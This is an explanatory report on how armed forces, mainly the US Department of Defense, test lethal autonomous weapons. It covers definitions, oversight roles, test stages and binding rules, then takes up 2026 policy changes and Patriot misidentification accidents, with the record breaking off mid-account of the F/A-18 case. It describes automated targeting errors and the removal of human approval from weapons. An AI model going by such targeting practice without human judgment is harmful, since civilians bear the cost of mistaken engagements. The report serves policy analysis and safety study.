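# Testing lethal autonomous weapons: safety, ethical judgement and the operator's role

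## Autonomous weapons and how armed forces test them

A lethal autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further action by the person who switched it on. Navies have used limited versions for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and the war in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards weapons that need less supervision. Armed forces test weapons before issuing them, and those tests have usually assumed a trained operator who will notice when something looks wrong and hold fire. Without that operator, testers have to check whether the weapon and the people who send it out can provide the same safeguard.

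### What counts as autonomous

The most widely cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group for attack, and engaging it means attacking it.

A guided missile that a pilot fires at a chosen enemy aircraft falls outside that definition. It is semi-autonomous, meaning that it should attack only what an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous system may still find and track possible targets, time the shot and steer the missile at the end, provided a person decides what to attack. The Pentagon also classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including those whose seekers find the target only after launch. With these, the label depends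 partly on tactics, because the crew must fire so that the chosen target is probably the only one in view when the seeker switches on.

An interceptor that defends a ship is usually an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Once the crew turns on its automatic mode, it detects incoming missiles and fires at them without further approval from the crew. An operator watches and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. This supervision does not make the weapon semi-autonomous, because the operator can veto an attack but does not choose the target.

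Loitering munitions are harder to classify. These are small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. If an operator watches the video and picks out a vehicle, the munition is semi-autonomous. If the operator supplies only an area and a description, such as a model of tank, and the software picks the tank, it is autonomous. The Pentagon lets an operator select a group instead of a single object, but it must be a particular group, such as a specific formation of tanks or a specific flotilla. Choosing a model of tank does not count as selecting a target, because a model is a type, not a particular group.

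The same airframe may or may not count as an autonomous weapon, depending on its software or the mode the operator has set, because the definition rests on the human's role in targeting, not on hardware. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, builds on this point and argues that the term should also cover software that directs other weapons by combining sensor feeds and assigning targets to many drones at once. That would matter a good deal for testing, since a team that examined only the drone could miss a fault in that software that sent it to the wrong place.

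The directive's wording may change. In June 2026 the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions and sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

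Senior officials can get Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons wrong. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that he was mistaken. Specialists also use the terms loosely. *Defining Autonomy*, also from CSIS, says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both can be true only if "fully autonomous" means something short of end to end.

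### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system recommends an action and a person must approve or reject it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. With a human out of the loop, nobody oversees the action. These definitions follow the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for the government teams that test such systems.

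These three are better understood as conditions that a single weapon can pass through within a few hours than as separate kinds of weapon. The guidebook gives a civilian-looking example in which a ground vehicle drives itself along clear roads, detects a construction crew, pulls over and signals a control room. A remote operator steers it through the single open lane, and then it drives itself again.

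A loitering munition could similarly fly to its search area supervised by an operator who can call it back (on the loop), lose its radio link behind a ridge and keep searching (out of the loop), then regain the link and request approval before it attacks (in the loop). Testing each condition separately would miss the changes between them. The Department of Defense tells testers to examine those handovers, as well as cases where the design relies on a person to intervene and nobody does.

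Armed forces want weapons that can work alone partly because most drones depend on a continuous radio link to an operator, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut. Another reason is staffing, since a typical strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to CSIS analysts. They also report that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides.

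Formally having a person in the loop guarantees little about what that person can do. In missile defence, an operator may have too little time to make any real judgement. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that the operator may simply trust the machine or refuse to trust it.

### The steps of a test programme

Suppose an armed service wants a munition that can find and destroy mobile air-defence launchers. It first sets requirements for how far the munition must fly, what it must recognise and how often it must hit. It also writes a concept of operations, which describes how, where and against whom troops will use the weapon. Testers are meant to take part at this stage to ensure that every requirement is measurable, but the Department of Defense concedes that their involvement has often been minimal. This early work ends with a decision on whether to begin formal development,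 known in the largest US programmes as Milestone B.

In developmental testing, which comes next, the manufacturer tests components and then larger assemblies, and independent government testers do their own work in laboratories, in simulation and on ranges. This stage includes verification, which means checking that the builders met the specification, and validation, which means checking that the specification suits the purpose. A munition might recognise 95 percent of launchers in its test images, as specified, but fail validation because all the images show launchers in the open and real crews park under trees. The results go mostly to engineers and the programme manager, who decide what to fix and when the design is ready to move on. In the United States, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees this stage and, for autonomous weapons, uses it to assess the risk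 of failures.

In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the range allows, against people playing an enemy who jams, hides and deceives. A munition that met its full specification can still fail at this stage because a tired crew cannot set it up in the rain. The services run the trials, while a separate Pentagon official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the standards, approves the test plans of major programmes and judges whether the weapons under that office's oversight have met the standards.

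That evidence helps officials decide whether to field the weapon, which means putting it into operational use or making it available for such use. Acquisition officials normally make this decision, though some autonomous weapons also need approval from top Pentagon officials. The Department of Defense directive counts a prototype as fielded once it goes into operational use, so the rules still apply to a weapon labelled experimental if troops are fighting with it.

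Testing continues after troops receive the weapon. The service that owns it collects data on its performance, tests any changes, and watches for shifts in the design or the battlefield that call for new trials. This testing used to be fairly light because acquisition rules assumed that a weapon would stay the same once troops had it. But developers may now update an autonomous system's software every week or even every day, and a change to the recognition software can alter what the weapon attacks.

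For this reason, the Department of Defense wants its testers to stop working in a fixed sequence, where each stage ends before the next begins, and to treat testing as one continuous activity from early research to years after fielding. According to the guidebook, this creates a conflict between delivering results fast enough to be useful and keeping the conclusions credible.

### What changes when the operator goes

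Trained operators spend years learning to avoid the dangers of their equipment, yet accidents with US military systems still kill people every year. An autonomous weapon removes the protection that a trained operator provides. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the work of avoiding those dangers then shifts "from the user to the designer, developer, and tester".

The practical work of preventing harm shifts toward testers, but commanders and operators remain responsible for using the weapon with care and within the law of war. Commanders now rely much more heavily on what testers found months or years earlier, under conditions that may differ from those on the day of use. Testers have to show that hazards are absent, which is far harder than showing that one exists.

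Much of what operators know is not written down. A soldier told to pick up a wrench without knocking anything over understands what is meant. The Department of Defense guidebook describes engineers trying to write that instruction as requirements for a robot arm. "The arm shall not contact objects" conflicts with "the arm shall grasp the tool", since a tool is an object. A list of objects to avoid fails when somebody leaves an unlisted one, such as a coffee cup, on the bench. Frustrated engineers may then remove the behaviour from the requirements as untestable, which leaves the designer guessing and the tester with nothing to measure against. The same problem arises, with much higher stakes, when a weapon must be instructed to attack launchers and leave civilian vehicles alone.

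Operators also adapt weapons to new uses. The GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was built to destroy fixed targets such as buildings, but aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. An autonomous weapon has no crew to improvise, so it is largely up to testers to show that it can do a new job safely.

Machine learning brings a different problem, because engineers train a model on examples instead of writing explicit rules, and the patterns it uses depend on those examples. A vision model might appear to recognise stop signs when it is really responding to a shade of red, and every test with a red stop sign would miss the fault. Nobody knows how such a model will behave in situations that have not been tested. With an ordinary bomb, engineers can use physics to work out what it will do from 6,000 metres if it falls accurately from 5,000 and from 7,000. There may be no comparable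 theory for predicting a learned model's behaviour from its test results.

Testers also cannot try every situation a weapon might face. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and other factors can combine in billions to trillions of ways. Ten factors with ten possible values each already give ten billion combinations, and a range running one trial a minute, day and night, would need about 19,000 years to test them all. Testers therefore have to choose which cases to run, and somebody has to decide how much confidence a small sample can justify.

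### A truck in the valley

In a hypothetical case, a unit sends a loitering munition to search a valley for air-defence launchers. An operator must approve each attack, but if the radio link fails, the munition is allowed to attack without approval within the valley for the next half hour. A few minutes in, jamming cuts the link. The camera then picks up a well-drilling rig, a heavy truck with a long steel mast folded along its back. People with water containers are standing around it. The training images included nothing like the rig, and the recognition software labels it a launcher with high confidence.

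Safety in this case means that the munition stays within the limits its users set when the link drops and the camera picks up something unfamiliar. If it destroys the rig, that is an unintended engagement, an attack on something the commander never meant to hit, even if every component met its specification. The Department of Defense's definition of failure includes jamming and unanticipated battlefield situations as causes, along with broken parts and bad code.

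If the label had been right and the truck was a launcher with a dozen civilians beside it, nothing would have malfunctioned, but somebody would still have to judge whether destroying it was worth the likely deaths, or whether waiting ten minutes would let the people leave. This ethical judgement requires more than a better camera. The Department of Defense admits that requirements do not specify ethical behaviour in a form that testers can check by experiment.

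Human-systems integration means designing and testing people, training, interface and machine together, which includes examining what happened before the link failed. The operator may not have known that the munition had never been trained on drilling rigs, or that there was a well in the valley. The screen may not have made clear that losing the link would change who approved an attack. If the link returns with eight seconds to spare, the operator sees a blurred truck and the word "launcher", and may accept the label because the machine supplied it, a tendency called automation bias that no test of the munition alone would reveal.

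Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. The designers could make the munition break off its attack whenever it loses its link, which would save the people at the well but also let any enemy with a jammer defeat the weapon. The Pentagon rules out the extreme version of this fix by specifying that reducing failures does not mean never attacking. The designers could instead have the munition request approval more often while the link holds, but an operator watching several munitions at once would then have less time to look at each truck.

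## What the rules require a test programme to show

Three Pentagon documents set out how to test autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 sets binding policy for the whole department. A manual from December 2024 gives procedures for operational testing, and a guidebook from September 2025 gives advice on developmental testing. Neither the directive nor the manual sets a maximum rate of mistaken attacks or a minimum number of trials, so officials have to judge case by case whether the evidence is good enough.

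### What the directive demands

The Department of Defense directive requires testing, training and doctrine together to provide "sufficient confidence" in how a weapon will behave. The weapon must "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A trial in which the opposing force uses the same decoy all week would not meet this requirement, because a real enemy would notice which decoys worked and build more of them.

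The weapon must also finish its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The munition in the valley may attack without approval for half an hour after its link fails. After that it must break off, because it cannot get input from the operator while the link is down. Testers can check both limits with a clock and a position log.

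The well-drilling rig is a harder case because the munition would destroy it inside the permitted valley and half hour, so limits on time and area would not protect the people around it. Their safety depends more on another requirement, that the weapon be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It gives no figure for "acceptable", but assigns the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

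Trained operators must also be able to readily understand the screen and controls. The display can help by showing which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. It must give clear feedback on the system's status, and operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A screen that did not show that a lost link changes who approves an attack would be hard to defend under this rule. However, the screen and controls only have to be clear to trained operators, and the armed service that owns the weapon certifies the training.

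The directive requires testers to look for behaviour that nobody designed or expected, and for vulnerability to cyber attack. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm in advance that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data. For example, if crews discover in the first week of a war that their munition mistakes drilling rigs for launchers, engineers will have to retrain it and distribute the fix.

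After the first operational tests, each change to the system needs enough testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. A weapon's operating state is its condition at a given moment, such as "searching with a link" or "searching without one". The state transition matrix is a table of the ways the weapon can move between states. A new state needs its own tests. A change to the matrix, such as letting the weapon go straight from a lost link to an attack, may require a new operational test of the whole system. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides how much retesting to order.

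These rules apply whichever purchasing route a programme takes. They do not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. The rules might therefore not cover command-post software that assigns targets to a group of drones, if the Pentagon treats it as a planning aid instead of part of the weapon. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends applying the directive's principles to all autonomous systems anyway, but only as best practice.

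The service buying the weapon designs and tests it, under the oversight of the two testing officials introduced earlier. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, the Pentagon's senior official for AI, issues guidance on testing the AI components. Commanders in the field must use each weapon in a manner consistent with its design and testing. A commander who used a munition in a city after testers had tried it only in open desert would have difficulty showing that this complied with the directive.

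### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining equipment, must also approve before fielding.

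The table below condenses what these officials have to verify at each point.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits, or makes the weapon stop or ask | No separate item |
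| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned way of using the weapon account for risks to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, along with monitoring for changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy action | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can correct the software quickly |
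| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and trained operators readily understand the interface |
| AI ethical principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | The legal review is complete |

The early review takes place before the final weapon is built, when little hardware may exist, so it mostly examines designs and plans. It also includes the only explicit check on risks to people and objects that are not targets. The later review has more evidence, but its list has no separate item for those risks. The general policy still covers them, and the reviewers must consider whether operators can follow the law of war.

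None of the three officials who approve fielding oversees testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering send representatives to a working group that supports the review. Neither has a vote on fielding, so a tester with doubts has to persuade the three officials who do.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review if they have no autonomous mode. Supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or occupied bases against attacks that are too fast or too numerous are also exempt, as long as they fire only at materiel, meaning equipment and not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Non-lethal weapons that act on equipment without physical force, such as jammers, are exempt too. A gun that shoots down drones over a base while an operator watches would be exempt, but it would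 need the review if it could pick out and fire at people climbing the fence. Exempt weapons must still be tested, and the programme is supposed to document why the exemption applies.

A weapon that has passed review may need another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive does not define how large the difference must be. A recognition model updated weekly could become very different from the approved version even if each change looked minor.

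In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review at the request of any of the four senior officials involved in it. The waiver covers the two approvals and the criteria in the table. On paper, the weapon must still meet the directive's separate testing requirements and undergo a legal review by its service, but the waiver removes the meeting at which senior officials would find out whether the testing was adequate. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver.

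Congress has since legislated on this. Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 is titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". According to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the section also adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

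### The argument over the 2023 text

The Pentagon presented the 2023 directive as a modest revision of its 2012 policy. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own account, states that the core of the policy remained unchanged and attributes the update to new technology, internal reorganisation and a changed security environment. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the directive to reporters, told the trade publication Breaking Defense and others that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

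The case for the revision was largely practical. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining how to get one, so a programme office might not have known whom to call. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the new working group would gather the information senior leaders needed, while the approval requirements stayed the same.

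Human Rights Watch criticised the directive in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*. It campaigns for a binding treaty that would require meaningful human control and ban weapons that operate without it. The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Pentagon officials decide what is appropriate. Another critic complained to Breaking Defense that the directive did nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons.

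The United States defended the word "appropriate" in a 2018 paper for UN talks, arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew facing a dozen missiles has less time to think than a team hunting a parked launcher. But this flexibility makes test results hard to judge. If operators had eight seconds to veto an attack and managed to do so in 60 percent of trials, the directive gives no basis for calling that a pass or a failure. A better-organised review makes it more likely that a senior official will see the result, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging it.

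### The ethical principles

The directive also requires the AI in a weapon to be consistent with five principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. The Department of Defense words them as follows, slightly shortened:

- **Responsible:** personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department "will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities".
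- **Traceable:** relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how to operate it, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation".
- **Reliable:** AI has "explicit, well-defined uses", and its safety, security and effectiveness are "subject to testing and assurance" within those uses throughout its life.
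- **Governable:** AI fulfils its intended functions, can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and allows people to disengage or deactivate a deployed system "that demonstrate[s] unintended behavior".

Much of this concerns people's conduct and the quality of their documentation. Testers can try out a shutdown command, but testing a munition on a range can hardly show whether its developers took deliberate steps. None of the principles mentions civilians or how to weigh their lives against a military target. The directive deals with those matters through the law of war and legal review. The guidebook acknowledges that there are no established standards for testing the principles, a problem that a later section examines.

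### What Manual 5000.101 adds

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) turns some of this policy into duties for testers. Operational testers must evaluate the five principles, system safety and how people and the machine work together. Their findings on all three count towards the overall judgment of whether the weapon is effective and suitable for use. A programme's test strategy must also "document and demonstrate" how the system follows the principles in its actual mission.

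The manual describes system safety as, for example, minimising accidents, mistakes or misuse that could unnecessarily harm "users, equipment, or other systems". That list omits bystanders. The directive's rules on unintended engagements give testers good reason to include them anyway, but a team that followed the list literally could write a safety evaluation that never considered the people at the well.

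The list for human-machine integration is much fuller. Testers have to examine:

- the tasks that the system and its operator are meant to do together, how they do them, and what could stop them;
- how usable the system and its interface are;
- how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does things nobody intended, how fast it responds and how much work it can handle;
- how well the user can predict and interpret its actions, including when it goes outside the conditions in which it should perform well;
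- whether there is confidence between the user and the system, and whether the user can interpret its decisions;
- whether the user can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome;
- whether the instructions and support are good enough for users to operate and maintain the system properly;
- how effective and suitable the human-machine team is as a whole.

The item on unexpected behaviour comes closest to the safeguard that a trained operator used to provide. Testers could have the munition label a truck as a launcher, then record how many operators notice and how many stop the attack. The item on confidence is weaker, because an operator can be confident in a system that is wrong. Unless testers read it together with the other items, they might score automation bias as a success.

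The term "workload" can also mislead. The manual uses it to measure how much work the system can handle, while researchers who study operators usually mean the mental effort a task demands of a person. Elsewhere, the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which could show that a crew was struggling to keep up. It sets no passing score for any of these measures.

Some of the strongest requirements concern data. The manual requires a separate set of test data that the developers never see. The set must represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, and include examples unlike those in the training data. For the munition, a good hidden set would include vehicles that have long folded structures but are not launchers. Someone still has to think of including a drilling rig, but the developers cannot train the model specifically to pass that test.

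Testers must also examine the model inside the complete weapon, since compressing it to fit a small onboard computer can change how it performs. Live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is, must include attempts to deceive the AI or corrupt its data. After the weapon is fielded, testers must support monitoring that can detect problems and return the weapon to an earlier software version or a safer mode.

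### The AI that the manual leaves out

These procedures centre on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples such as pictures marked "launcher" or "truck". The Department of Defense manual expressly excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. It also excludes generative AI, which includes large language models, and other advanced types of AI. The department intended to add these once test procedures for them had matured.

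A future munition might recognise launchers with a supervised model, evade air defences with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and use a language model to turn a commander's order into a search plan. The manual provides procedures only for the recognition model. The other two could still cause an unintended engagement, because an evasive turn might carry the munition over a village and a misread order might send it there.

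The directive's requirement for rigorous testing still applies to the complete weapon, so the service cannot leave those parts untested and has to devise its own methods. For weapons overseen by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that office has to decide whether those methods are adequate. Two services could choose different methods for much the same software. The manual excludes generative models, yet test plans must allow for "hallucinations", meaning nonsensical or unfaithful generated content, which is a fault of those models.

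This gap has become more important since 2024. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, reports that the Pentagon has announced a network of AI agents to support commanders in battle management and targeting. Such agents are probably built on generative models, and their suggestions could determine where weapons go even if the agents themselves do not count as weapons.

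### Advice for developmental testers

The September 2025 guidebook covers the earlier stage, when engineers can still change the design fairly cheaply. The Department of Defense says the guidebook "is not a directive" and does not claim that its methods are enough to guarantee success. A programme manager can skip one of those methods without breaking a rule, unless a contract or an approved test plan requires it, but skipping developmental testing altogether breaks Directive 3000.09. Manual 5000.101 is also binding, although the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for programmes that office oversees.

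The guidebook describes 29 methods and matches them to a series of challenges, and a companion volume covers the testing of AI itself. The guidebook treats safety, ethics and human-autonomy teaming as separate challenges, each with its own list of methods. Participants in a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems rated safety the most critical challenge. According to the guidebook, questionnaires about users' opinions of a system are not enough to assess teaming, and reaction time and accuracy may miss much of how people perform in a complicated operation.

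The table shows the nine methods recommended for ethics and three others for comparison.

| Method | What it involves | Safety | Ethics | Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific test and analysis techniques | Using statistics to choose and analyse trials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assurance cases | Setting out a structured argument backed by evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live, virtual and constructive testing | Mixing real equipment, people in simulators and simulated forces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
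| System-theoretic process analysis | Tracing how control of a system can become unsafe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runtime assurance | Having a trusted monitor override the main software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human-autonomy team performance | Measuring how well people and machine work together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task-based certification | Approving a system for particular tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cognitive instrumentation | Recording what goes on inside the decision software | No | Yes | Yes |
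| Post-acceptance testing | Testing after the service takes delivery | No | Yes | No |
| Formal verification | Proving mathematically that software has a property | Yes | No | No |
| Code isolation | Separating critical software from the rest | Yes | No | No |
| Test user interface | Giving testers a view of the system and control over it | No | No | Yes |

The first seven methods apply to all three challenges. The guidebook's summary matrix adds an end-to-end process for combining evidence from different tests, which also applies to every challenge. This overlap is useful because a single trial can produce several kinds of evidence. If testers cut the munition's link in a simulator and show it a drilling rig, they can record whether it stays within its limits, whether anyone can reconstruct why it attacked, and whether the operator understood what was happening.

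Ethics has nine listed methods, compared with eighteen for safety and seventeen for teaming. All nine also apply to other challenges, and none is specific to testing moral judgement. A programme could use all nine and still have no agreed way to decide whether the munition should have waited for the people at the well to leave.

### Rules outside the United States

The UK's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which covers all the Ministry of Defence's uses of AI, not just weapons. It sets out how project teams should apply the ministry's five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Major defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for this work. Human-centricity has no direct counterpart on the American list. It requires teams to assess a system's good and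 bad effects on people throughout its life, which gives British testers a clearer reason to ask about bystanders.

Britain is also bound by Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol and conducts its legal reviews under its own policy. Article 36 does not specify any tests, but a lawyer can hardly assess an autonomous weapon without evidence of which targets it selects.

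The broadest international statement on testing is a 2023 declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy, which 58 countries had endorsed when the guidebook came out. As the Department of Defense summarises it, states should test military AI appropriately and rigorously, within well-defined uses and throughout its life, and should check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, but the declaration has no review process. Britain, France, Japan and Australia have endorsed it, while Russia, China, India and Iran have not.

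Talks at the United Nations have produced less detail. The governments involved have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). In November 2026 a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text, as *The Science Diplomat* reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The conference left open whether the rules would be legally binding, and for now its decision imposes no testing requirement. Eleven guiding principles that states adopted in 2019 make risk assessment part of designing, testing and deploying such weapons, but each state decides for itself what that involves.

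### The overdue revision

The June 2026 presidential memorandum's deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September. As of early December, no revised version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the latest available and nobody outside government can tell what an update would change for testing. In June, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the once-obscure directive as at the centre of an argument in Washington over guardrails for military AI.

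In the memorandum, the White House says it wants AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the new directive has to be consistent with that policy. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action when needed. Testers could examine this by measuring how often operators notice a fault and how quickly they correct it. The memorandum neither uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor tells the Pentagon to remove it. It also calls for faster adoption and fewer barriers to deployment, which could put pressure on any review that takes months.

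The same memorandum ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by early October. These methods could fill some of the gaps in Manual 5000.101, but officials may classify them, and the memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate". It also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress supplies the money.

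Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, from July 2026, discusses the rewrite alongside a dispute earlier in the year, when the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic for refusing contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute suggests that Pentagon leaders want fewer outside limits on how they use AI. If they succeed, the Pentagon will have to rely more on its own testing.

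A new Pentagon targeting doctrine, approved in April, goes further than the directive. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, it envisages a shift from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That shift would make it more important to test whether a person who is only watching can notice an error and intervene. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, a stricter standard than Directive 3000.09 requires.

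In late September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approvals for counter-drone systems, some of which may fall under the directive's exemptions for defensive weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must also issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Avoiding duplicate reviews saves time, which matters to a base under drone attack, but it also means a mistake in the first review can affect every unit that relies on it. A system tested beside an empty desert runway may also behave differently near a town.

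A second September memo may change who does the testing. It created Project Agincourt, which aims to establish a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* recommends watching a new Pentagon office for developmental testing and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would create a similar command with its own authority over operational testing. Either arrangement could put testers closer to the troops who will use the weapons, which should make trials more realistic, but it could also leave testers working for the commander who most wants the weapon in service.

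## What accidents with automated weapons have shown

Air-defence weapons that can fire without a person's approval have been in service since the 1980s, and a few have shot down the wrong aircraft. Investigators later reconstructed what the radar showed, what the crew believed and who gave which order. They found some faults that testing had missed, and others that had turned up in tests and exercises years earlier but that nobody had fixed.

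### How Patriot fires

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot, on and off, since the late 1970s.

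Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded skies where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first issued Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because incoming ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. According to Hawley, the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war and trusted the automatic mode more than it should have, while reducing its crews' experience and training.

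### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado's flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

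The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that several safeguards had failed together. The computer's criteria were very broad because they had to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

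The next safeguard was identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that sends an aircraft a coded signal and checks for a coded reply. The Tornado did not reply. Ground crew had found its encrypted IFF working before the engines started, but the power supply to it had probably failed since then without setting off a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted mode, but the missile battery had not loaded the codes for it.

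The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats but had not practised recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

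The crew had followed their rules of engagement, which let them fire in self-defence at anything classified as an anti-radiation missile. The British summary describes the crew launching their missile but does not give the system's mode. The mode may have made little difference, because a crew that accepts the classification and fires produces the same result as a system that fires unless someone objects.

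The United States and Britain emphasised different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF on the aircraft, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a working IFF would have prevented the shot, but five of the eight contributing factors it listed concerned the Patriot battery. A test team with only the American explanation might have fixed the transponder and left the broad criteria alone.

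### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, had named Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last email home. On 2 April White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

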